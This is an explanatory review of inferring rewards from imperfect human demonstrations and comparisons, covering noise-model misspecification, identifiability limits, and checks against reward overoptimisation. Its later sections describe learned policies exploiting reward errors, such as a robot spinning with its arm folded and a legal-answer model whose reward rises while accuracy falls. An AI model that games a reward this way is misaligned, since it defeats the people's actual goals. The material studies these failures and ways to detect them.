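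Short-sightedness is one common cause of systematic error. Someone offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days usually picks the $110, but after 30 days the same person may take the $100 immediately rather than wait another day. A learner that is given only the second choice underestimates how much they value the extra $10. False beliefs also cause errors. Shah and colleagues simulate an overconfident walker who takes a short path beside dangerous ground because she underestimates her chance of slipping. A learner that assumes her beliefs are accurate infers that she hardly minds the danger. A demonstrator may also have lacked the better option or failed to notice it.

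### How short-sightedness becomes a reward

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem on a 5 × 5 grid of ice with holes and two reward cells, each worth between 0 and 4. In one case, a walker heads for a nearby reward at the bottom of the grid instead of a more distant one at the top. A Boltzmann-rational walker would do this only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. But a walker who plans at most four steps ahead can't see the top reward.

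A simplified version, without slipping or discounting, shows how the inference goes wrong. Suppose the bottom reward is 1 and the top reward is 4, and the learner initially considers all 25 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 4 equally likely. The learner then sees the walker go down once.

1. The learner assumes that she compared both rewards, so the probability of going down is σ(β(bottom − top)), where σ is the logistic function.
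2. With a β of 10, this probability is almost 1 if the bottom reward is larger and 0.5 if the two are equal. For the true pair it is σ(−30), or about 1 in 10 trillion.
3. The learner multiplies each pair's prior probability by this figure and rescales the results to add up to 1. Almost all the probability goes to pairs in which the bottom reward is at least as large as the top one.

The table compares this learner with others. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a learner gives to the true pair, so lower is better.

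| Learner's assumption | Average inferred reward: bottom, top | Probability that top is larger | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing observed yet | 2.0, 2.0 | 40% | 3.2 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 2.6, 1.4 | 12% | 5.6 |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | 2.8, 1.2 | 0.001% | 32.5 |
| Plans four steps ahead | 2.2, 2.0 | 36% | 3.1 |

Both Boltzmann learners end up further from the truth than they started. Lowering β makes the learner less confident but doesn't change the direction of the mistake. The learner with the correct model infers only that the bottom reward is probably above zero. If it acted on its average reward estimates, it would also go down, but it still assigns a 36% probability to the top reward being larger.

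A second observation distinguishes between the explanations. Suppose the walker starts from a cell where both rewards are within four steps, and goes up. The learner with the correct model infers a reward of 1.5 at the bottom and 2.9 at the top. The Boltzmann learner with a β of 10 becomes 99.97% sure that the two rewards are equal. It therefore predicts that she will go each way half the time from both cells, although she would always go down from one and up from the other.

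One way to recognise a systematic error is to check whether the demonstrator's choice flips when something changes that the reward shouldn't depend on, such as the distance to the better option. If it does, the noise model is probably treating a limitation of the demonstrator as a preference. The test requires demonstrations that vary this factor. Even with them, a learner that can assign a separate reward to each step could still explain the flip as a preference for particular paths.

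### A correct model against a default Boltzmann model

Chan and colleagues tested this more broadly by simulating demonstrators with known flaws. They started from the Bellman update, the standard calculation of a state's value from the rewards and values that follow it, and changed one part at a time. Shortening the planning horizon produces myopia. Changing the transition probabilities produces optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control, and changing the rewards produces loss aversion.

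The main tests used 20 randomly generated tasks, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate reward functions. One learner used the correct model of the demonstrator's flaw, and the other always assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a β of 10. Both computed exact Bayesian probabilities, so the difference between them came from the noise model, not poor optimisation.

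Guessing uniformly among 64 candidates gives a log loss of 4.16. The default Boltzmann model could do worse, so Chan and colleagues conclude that it can be better to skip inference and keep the prior. In their chart, the harm from using the wrong model is much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. They found the same in a driving simulator.

When the learner modelled the demonstrator correctly, irrational demonstrators were often more informative than rational ones. In the driving task, a simulated driver merged into another lane, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. The table shows the results when the learner knew how many steps ahead the driver planned. The last two columns come from a different inference method that returns a single reward. Returns are scaled so that the best trajectory scores 1 and driving straight on at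 constant speed scores 0.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine with true reward | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among four weights gives a log loss of 1.386, so the driver who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about her preference. She merged in much the same way whatever it was. Drivers who planned less far ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference.

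A reward with a cosine of only 0.350 still led to 86% of the best return, so a bad log loss does not necessarily mean a reversal. The most accurate reward did not lead to the highest return. The single-reward method started its search from the true weights, an advantage that no real learner has.

An imperfect model of the demonstrator's irrationality can still help. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree did much better than the Boltzmann default. So did a learner that modelled myopia as a short planning horizon when the demonstrator actually discounted the future too steeply, and vice versa. But modelling the wrong flaw can cause new errors. Shah and colleagues point out that if a learner attributes the student's missed deadline to overvaluing immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing all night. It might then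 delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

### When a small modelling error causes a large reward error

These experiments compare correct models with clearly wrong ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. It describes the reward by parameters θ and measures the noise model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real policy and the assumed one.

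Their negative result applies to any task with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The demonstrations are also the actions with the highest probability density under the real policy, so the construction doesn't rely on improbable data.

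They illustrate it with a single choice of a number a between 0 and 1, where the reward is

r(a) = a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ)

Low numbers have the highest reward when θ is near 0, and high numbers do when θ is near 1. Suppose the true θ is close to 0 and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, except that she is about a billion times as likely as she should be to choose a number in a window one trillionth wide around 0.99. She still picks a number in that window only about once in 1,700 choices, and her policy's divergence from a Boltzmann policy is about 0.01. But a learner that observes only the choice 0.99 infers that θ is close to 1.

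The paper's example uses an action of exactly 1, where the formula gives a reward of 0 for every θ below 1, so the inference wouldn't go to that end. The published theorem states that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. That is too strong, because an inferred value in the middle of a range is never further than half the range from the truth. The argument does support a lower bound of a quarter of that squared distance.

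Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice. The bias falls exactly on the observed actions, and numbers just outside the window are a billion times less likely than those inside it. A larger sample would also show that the demonstrator mostly picks low numbers.

### When reward error stays in proportion

Their positive result requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, as θ moves away from the value that best explains an action, the log-probability of that action must fall at least as fast as a downward parabola. The constant c measures how sharply the parabola curves. The bound is then

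average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector, θ* the true one, and D the divergence averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ̃ with the highest average log-likelihood. By log-concavity, the average log-likelihood at θ* is lower than at θ̃ by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two. This gap is at most D, because no model predicts the demonstrator better than her own policy, and the assumed model's average log-likelihood at θ* is exactly D below that policy's. So c/2 times the squared distance is at most D. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the real and the assumed policy, but this version needs it only for the assumed one, where a researcher can check it.

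The bound is linear in the squared error, so the error may shrink more slowly than the divergence. Suppose a learner uses a logistic model to infer the difference in value between two options, and limits that difference to between −3 and 3. The smallest c is then about 0.045. A divergence of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.67, and reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the allowed error only about tenfold, to 0.07.

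An error of 0.67 can hide a reversed preference. If the better option is worth 0.14 more, the model predicts that the demonstrator will pick it 53.5% of the time. If a systematic error reduces this to 46.5%, the divergence is just under 0.01, but the inferred difference is −0.14, which ranks the worse option higher.

Log-concavity can also fail for a Boltzmann model. In Hong and colleagues' example, a 3 × 3 grid, going up from the centre is best when θ is low or high but not in between. Going up is then evidence for two separate ranges of θ, and a learner may settle on the wrong one. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a unique θ, so their bound is consistent with the earlier theorems on wrong discount factors and dynamics, in which many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

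For myopia, they prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. This bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it permits a divergence of 667. The bound shows that the reward error shrinks to zero as the bias does, but not that a given amount of bias is safe.

### Simulated biases and ten human players

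Hong and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence about typical errors. In three small grid worlds, a demonstrator could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Some demonstrators underestimated the 30% chance that a step would go astray, and others discounted the future too steeply. The reward error grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and a small divergence always came with a small error.

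In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, the learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The results were similar for simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power and for pilots who had not finished learning.

Hong and colleagues tested real human errors by having ten people play a version of the game with a few fixed actions. Most had trouble allowing for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on all the runs and treated it as the true demonstrator. They then mixed the clone into a near-optimal policy in increasing proportions and used each mixture as the learner's noise model. The reward error fell without sudden jumps as the noise model approached the clone.

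This evidence is encouraging but narrow. In every experiment, the learner inferred one number within a fixed range, so there was little opportunity for one feature's weight to compensate for an error in another's. In the human test, each improvement to the model also moved the estimate directly towards the right answer. A researcher who fixes one bias but overlooks another cannot be sure that the estimate will improve.

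### What the bound promises outside the demonstrated region

The bound limits the error in the reward's parameters, not the loss in true return. Hong and colleagues explain that they can't bound performance without knowing where the reward will be used, because a new environment may amplify a small error in those parameters.

The courier's true reward is deliveries minus complaints. If the learner infers a weight of −0.9 for complaints instead of −1, the inferred and true returns differ by at most 0.15 in the demonstrations, where complaints never exceed 1.5. If a new policy then adds 95 deliveries and 100 complaints, the inferred return rises by 5 while the true return falls by 5.

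If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the inferred and true changes in return can differ by at most the length of the parameter error vector times the length of the change in feature counts. An inferred gain larger than this product guarantees that the true return also rises. Here the product is 0.1 × 138, or 13.8, so the inferred gain of 5 is too small to guarantee this. The further a policy's feature counts move from those of the demonstrations, the larger the inferred gain has to be.

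This protection largely disappears when the reward is a neural network. Two networks with nearly equal parameters may score an unfamiliar state very differently, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may not vary smoothly with their parameters. The divergence also covers only states that the demonstrator visits, so her behaviour in other states cannot increase it.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

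A noise model assumes a choice set, the options the demonstrator was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A learner whose assumed choice set includes both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

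Since the shopper effectively had one option, her purchase is no evidence of her preferences. Suppose the learner considers it equally likely that the cheap pack is better by 2 or worse by 2, and assumes a β of 1. Each purchase then multiplies the odds in favour of the flashy pack by 7.4, so after five purchases they are 22,000 to 1. The short-sighted walker is a similar case, because she never considered the distant reward.

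Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by whether the best option was available to the demonstrator and by how the assumed choice set differs from the real one. They tested each kind 24 times on simulated grids with lava and a goal. Regret is the true return lost compared with a learner that knows the real choice set, so a negative figure means the error helped.

| Was the best option open to the demonstrator? | Assumed choice set | Mean regret |
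|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omits some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Omits some and adds others | 2.059 |

The first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator would choose the same option from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain. The expected regret is therefore zero when both directions are equally likely. The error is harmless only on average, so a designer who omits a particular option may still lose return.

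The last row contains the reversals. Suppose four routes are worth 0, 1, 3 and 5, and the demonstrator can use only the first two, so she picks the one worth 1. A learner that assumes she chose among the routes worth 1, 3 and 5 infers the opposite of her preferences, because she seems to have picked the worst. The mean regret of 2.059 depends heavily on a few such cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The median regret was zero for every kind of error.

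Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, so that the learner is less likely to omit a real option. In the route example, adding the route worth 0 gives the learner at least one option that the demonstrator was right to reject. A larger set doesn't help with the peanut shopper, who had nothing to reject, and adding packs she never noticed makes the problem worse.

The advice can also fail when the demonstrator has alternatives. In another test, the simulated demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner assumed she also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The best route she considered was long and crossed lava, and the learner's regret was 0.666. However, if the demonstrator does something outside the set of options the learner assumed, the learner can easily detect that the set is wrong and fall back on a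 safe policy.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate rewards from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner can't infer a person's errors along with their reward without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

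A driver who takes the motorway every day may like it and plan well, dislike it and always do the opposite of what she wants, or have no preferences and take it regardless. All three descriptions predict every trip perfectly, so observing more trips cannot show which is correct. If every reward remains possible, then for any policy the learner chooses, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer.

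Researchers usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the reward and the planner. Any correct pair also determines the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. That program needs only a few more instructions to output a reward of zero and a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward, so this pair is one of the simplest explanations even though it reveals nothing about what the person wants. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds very little, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

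They conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer, because it has to record details such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate than for wine. The other results also depend on the programming language, because a contrived language could give the reasonable explanation the shortest program. But the sign problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is the worst of the three for reward extrapolation because the learner would optimise in exactly the wrong direction.

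### Replies to the impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless, because people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. A learner needs some of the same "normative assumptions", for instance about what counts as roughly rational. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because it doesn't allow for bias.

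Shah and colleagues looked for weaker assumptions. They assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who consistently minimises a reward behaves just like someone who maximises its negative. So they also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks. If the demonstrator heads straight for a prize that she is known to want, the learner can reject the theory that she does the opposite of what she wants.

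Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning and then searched for the reward that would make it reproduce the observed behaviour. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned so inexactly that the resulting errors far outweighed this benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong noise model often did better. Chan and colleagues instead gave their learner a perfect model of each bias, to measure how much modelling biases could help at best.

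### Supervised Reward Inference

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tasks with known rewards but doesn't model the planner. It trains a network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. For each training task, the network receives a set of trajectories and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network summarises the trajectories, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions.

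In the earlier grid example, suppose the training tasks cover all 25 pairs of rewards equally and every walker plans four steps ahead. Among the tasks in which the walker goes down, the bottom reward averages 2.2 and the top reward 2.0. Predicting these averages minimises the squared error, and they match what a learner with the correct model would infer. The network reaches them without being given any description of myopia.

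Schwarzer and colleagues prove that this holds in general with enough data. The predictions converge to the average reward given the behaviour, and the best policy for that average has the highest expected true return, as Ramachandran and Amir showed for Bayesian learners. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, that the labelled states cover the whole state space, and that new demonstrators make the same kinds of errors as those in the training data.

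They tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In the hardest version, the arm in the demonstrations circled a wrong position instead of approaching the goal. The table shows how close the final policy came to the goal, where 1 means reaching it and 0 means no progress.

| Labelled tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
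| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Three standard imitation methods scored zero or below on both tasks. In another test, the demonstrations showed the arm only gesturing towards where the object should go, without picking anything up. The learned reward still led to a policy that scored 0.82 by doing something no demonstration had shown. On Shah and colleagues' grid-world benchmark, the method came close to the best possible score for every type of biased demonstrator and always matched or beat their learned planner. This supports the view that the earlier method's weak point was its planning network. However, the learner had 5,000 labelled examples, each containing a complete policy.

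Schwarzer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to gaps in the labels. If the labelled states missed regions that a policy might explore, the learned reward sometimes had false peaks there, and the policy settled on them. The usual remedy of keeping the policy close to the demonstrations isn't available when the demonstrations are bad. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to the labelled states instead, or collecting new labels for the states it visits during training.

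For real people, the labels are the hardest part to obtain. Chan and colleagues used simulated demonstrators because an experimenter who asks people for their true rewards must assume that their answers are unbiased. A researcher can instead assign a goal, as Hong and colleagues did for the ten players of their lander game. This works if people pursue assigned goals the way they pursue their own, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

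## Checking the reward before and during optimisation

Experimenters who assign people a goal can compare the inferred reward with the true one, but in a real task there is usually no true reward available for comparison. Four checks are still possible, in order of increasing effort: test the noise model on the existing data, refit the reward under other noise models, score behaviour that is better than the demonstrations, and optimise in steps while collecting fresh feedback.

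### Testing the noise model on the data

A test of fit can reject a noise model only if the data contains more observed frequencies than the model has free parameters. A Bradley-Terry model of four items has three free parameters, which are differences in score. If judges compare all six pairs, there are three more frequencies than parameters, so the fit can be tested. The earlier chain had only three comparisons, so it could not test the fit.

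Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model can exactly represent a set of preferences if and only if each item can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of preferring one item to another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so the log-odds of A over C must be the sum of the other two log-odds.

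Suppose A is better than B by 2, B is better than C by 2, and judges answer at random 10% of the time. They pick the better item 84.3% of the time in the two neighbouring pairs and 93.4% of the time when comparing A with C. The log-odds are 1.68, 1.68 and 2.65. The first two add up to 3.36, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the neighbouring pairs predicts that A beats C 96.6% of the time. Judges need to compare each pair about 490 times for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between this prediction and the actual 93.4% at the 5% significance level.

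More data doesn't remove the error caused by fitting the wrong model. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072 when preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. When they didn't, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6.

If each pair appears only once, the data contain no frequencies to test. Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the winning and losing responses are independent, given the prompt. For example, if someone wrote each better response by editing the worse one, the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong. They warn that independence is hard to test in complex data.

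A test of independence can also raise a false alarm. Suppose half of all items are good, half are bad, and good items have a reward 2 higher than bad ones. If a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly compares random pairs, the winner is good in 69% of comparisons and the loser is good in 31%. If the two outcomes were independent, both items would be good in 21% of comparisons, but both are actually good in 25%.

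Under Boltzmann rationality with a constant β, equal differences in value must produce equal error rates. To test this, a researcher needs grounds other than the fitted reward for treating two differences as equal. Suppose a driver's faster route saves ten minutes in both the morning and the evening, and she takes it on 95% of mornings but only 75% of evenings. The log-odds are 2.94 and 1.10, so either her β is 2.7 times as high in the morning or ten minutes are worth more to her then, and the researcher can't tell which from her route choices alone.

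Choices that trade one feature directly against another are a stronger test of the learned reward. In the earlier speed and safety example, the learner inferred a weight of 5 for speed and 1 for safety from separate choices. These weights predict that the demonstrator would choose a unit of speed over a unit of safety 98% of the time, but she does so only 27% of the time.

A good fit doesn't show that the reward is right. If a judge notices only one complaint in five but otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of the judge's choices still add up perfectly, but they fit the wrong reward. The data also can't rule out a Boltzmann model if the learner may assign any reward to any step. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of data.

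### Refitting under other noise models

A practitioner rarely knows the right noise model, but can work out how wrong the assumed one would have to be to change the decision. In the speed and safety example, suppose the demonstrator's β for speed was k times her β for safety. A unit of speed is then worth 5/k units of safety. The table shows the value of k at which each of three possible trades becomes a mistake.

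| Speed gained per unit of safety lost | Change in inferred return | The trade is wrong if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | +4 | 5 |
| 3 | +14 | 15 |

If k were 5 and she got a choice about speed right 99% of the time, she would get an equally important choice about safety right only 73% of the time. Someone who knows her can judge whether that is plausible. Even a slight variation in her care would make the first trade unsafe to recommend, while the third would be wrong only if her care varied enormously.

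For comparisons, a practitioner can vary the assumed lapse rate. In the earlier chain, the inferred order of A and B flips at an assumed rate of about 7%. The range of assumed rates should be wide, as the earlier gamble shows. The gamble leads to either outcome A (worth 1) or a disaster (worth −50), and the safe alternative is B (worth 0). With a true lapse rate of 10%, judges prefer A to B in 70.8% of comparisons and B to the disaster in 95%. The table shows what a learner trained on only these two pairs would infer at each assumed lapse rate.

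| Assumed lapse rate | How far the disaster falls below B | Highest chance of disaster at which the gamble beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 23% |
| 5% | 3.6 | 21% |
| 9% | 5.2 | 16% |
| 10% | no limit | 0% |

Under refits that assume lapse rates of 0%, 5% and 9%, a 10% chance of disaster is acceptable. Their agreement is misleading, because the true threshold is just under 2%. At a lapse rate of 10%, random answers explain every vote for the disaster, so the comparisons no longer limit how bad it could be. If the strongest preference in the data is 95%, the lapse rate could be as high as 10%, and the refits should include that value.

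Agreement between refits means little if all the models share a wrong assumption. Every model in these two tables assumes that people usually choose what they value, so none of them would detect the driver who keeps missing his exit. A feasible reward set covers many more possibilities, but it depends on someone's estimate of how suboptimal each demonstrator is.

### Scoring behaviour better than the demonstrations

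The next check tests the reward on behaviour it was not trained on, including some that is better than any demonstration. Accuracy on the training comparisons is a poor substitute. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. From the third column of the table onwards, each cell gives the result for the policy trained on the learned reward, then the result for the policy trained on the true reward.

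| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

Each learned reward scored the worse policy higher, even though the training runs came from an expert with varying amounts of noise and included successful runs.

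In the feeding task, most runs approached the mouth from the front. The reward rose as the signed distance between spoon and mouth fell, so a spoon behind the person's head scored better than one at the mouth. In the reaching task, the reward correctly ranked a robot with a folded arm below one that touched the target. But it ranked both below a robot that folded its arm and spun very fast, because high speed was slightly correlated with success in the training data.

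Tien and colleagues also varied the errors in the labels. They simulated a Boltzmann-rational judge, a short-sighted one, one who skipped pairs of poor runs, and one who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than rewards that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels on the training distribution, but further from it on the states that the policies visited during optimisation.

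An inferred reward can have a low average error and still produce a bad policy. Suppose true values range from 0 to 1, and the inferred reward is exact except that it scores one worthless behaviour at 2. If that behaviour makes up 0.1% of the training data, the average error is only 0.002, but an optimiser chooses the behaviour every time and gets a true reward of 0. If every behaviour made up at least 0.1% of the data, an average error below 0.001 would rule this out, because the errors on the worthless behaviour and the best one must add up to at least 1 for the worthless one to overtake it.

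Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough error in the learned reward on the data distribution guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed error, some data distributions allow a very bad one.

Before collecting new scores, a practitioner can check whether the training comparisons provide any information about the new behaviour. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure called connectivity, which is low if two rewards can nearly agree on the training comparisons but differ widely on the behaviour of interest. Connectivity is zero for the courier demonstrations because the number of complaints was always half the number of deliveries.

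They also trained rewards on four public data sets and tested them on comparisons from one of the four. The two data sets with the lowest connectivity to the test comparisons gave accuracies of 74% and 75%, and the one with the highest connectivity gave 78%. The test set's own training data gave the best accuracy, 82%, with lower connectivity than the 78% set but larger differences in reward. Low connectivity is therefore a sign that a reward may be inaccurate, but a reward can also be inaccurate when connectivity is high.

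The check requires a few runs, either by a better demonstrator or built by hand, and a measure of success that doesn't share the original judge's errors. For the courier, that measure could be the number of complaints in customer records. Brown and colleagues ran a similar check on D-REX by plotting predicted against true returns for agents trained longer than the demonstrator.

Another learned model may not be a good independent measure. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two learned judges from different model families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

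A reward that passes this check may still fail on behaviour nobody thought to test. A set of excellent reaching runs would not have included a robot spinning with its arm folded. The test set should contain strange and deliberately bad behaviour as well as good runs, although the optimiser can try far more behaviours than a person can think of.

### Optimising in steps

The last check is made during optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true return changes as a language model is optimised against an inferred reward. A large reward model served as the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses without error. Smaller models were trained on these labels to infer the reward. Gao and colleagues then optimised against the inferred reward using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates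 n responses and keeps the one with the highest inferred reward.

The true return first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, the gain in true return was close to

best-of-n: d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not an inverse temperature. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is largest when choosing from about 150 responses and zero when choosing from about 24 million. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

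More comparisons raised the true return and reduced overoptimisation, though fewer than about 2,000 had very little effect. The labels contained no errors, so label noise can't explain the decline.

Random error in the inferred reward doesn't easily explain a reversal, where the true reward falls as the inferred one rises, either. Gao and colleagues show that if the inferred reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the true reward keeps rising with the inferred one but more slowly, at half the rate if the true reward and the noise have equal variance. A reversal requires another kind of error, such as one that is larger in the behaviour that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a reward that is too high by a constant, which is harmless.

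*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They found that the highest achievable true return grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. On the simplest form of this law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

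The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. However, the learner's noise model was also Bradley-Terry, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the noise model is wrong.

Only someone who measures the true return can see the peak. A practitioner can optimise briefly, ask judges to compare the new policy's behaviour with that of the last accepted policy, and continue only if they prefer the new one. If judges prefer the new policy 60% of the time, about 150 comparisons give an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the same chance requires about 620. The practitioner can also add these comparisons to the training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each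 round helps less.

The decline can start early, and the reward alone may not show it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a language model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

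*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes ways the true return can change other than rising and then falling, including immediate decline and decline followed by improvement. Stopping at the first decline can therefore miss a later gain, but continuing is hard to justify without a specific reason to expect one.

Fresh comparisons help only if the judge can see what went wrong. Suppose the learner has given complaints too little weight, as in the earlier courier example. A judge who weighs complaints correctly and follows the Bradley-Terry model would prefer the careful courier to the reckless one 95% of the time, which would correct the reward. But if that judge noticed only one complaint in five, they would prefer the reckless courier 73% of the time. Each new round of comparisons would then reinforce the error, and only an independent count of complaints would reveal it.

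### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

An ensemble is a set of rewards trained separately, usually on the same data. If its members disagree about some behaviour, the data probably don't determine how good that behaviour is. The optimiser can use the average score, the average minus a penalty for disagreement, or the lowest score. The last two are pessimistic because they lower the reward for uncertain behaviour.

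A practitioner has to put the ensemble members' scores on a common scale before combining them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. If the constants differ between members, the lowest or median score is meaningless. They fix this by penalising pairs of scores whose sum is far from zero.

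The courier example shows when pessimism works. Any complaint weight below 2 fits the demonstrations. The table compares two ensembles, one whose members differ widely and one trained on the answers of the judge who misses most complaints.

| Weights on complaints | Careful courier: average, lowest | Reckless courier: average, lowest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1, 1.8 | 3.0, 0.6 | 0, −6.4 | Careful |
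| 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | 5.4, 5.25 | 6.4, 6.0 | Reckless |

In the first row, the members disagree because the data don't determine the weight, and both rules choose the careful courier. In the second row, all members share the judge's error, so both rules choose the reckless courier.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no overoptimisation under best-of-n when responses were scored by the lowest reward in the ensemble or penalised for disagreement between the reward models. Averaging the rewards did lead to overoptimisation when 25% of the labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the first two methods prevented overoptimisation completely only when combined with a small penalty on distance from the initial policy.

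Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked for errors that ensembles miss. They trained 25 reward models per task and size, from five pretrained models. Accuracy on held-out data barely varied, but models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Ensembles with varied pretraining worked better than those that varied only the later training, and both worked better than single models. But all members shared some errors. Optimised assistants overused formulaic answers, and summarisation models wrote summaries that were too long when trained for quality and too short when trained for factual accuracy.

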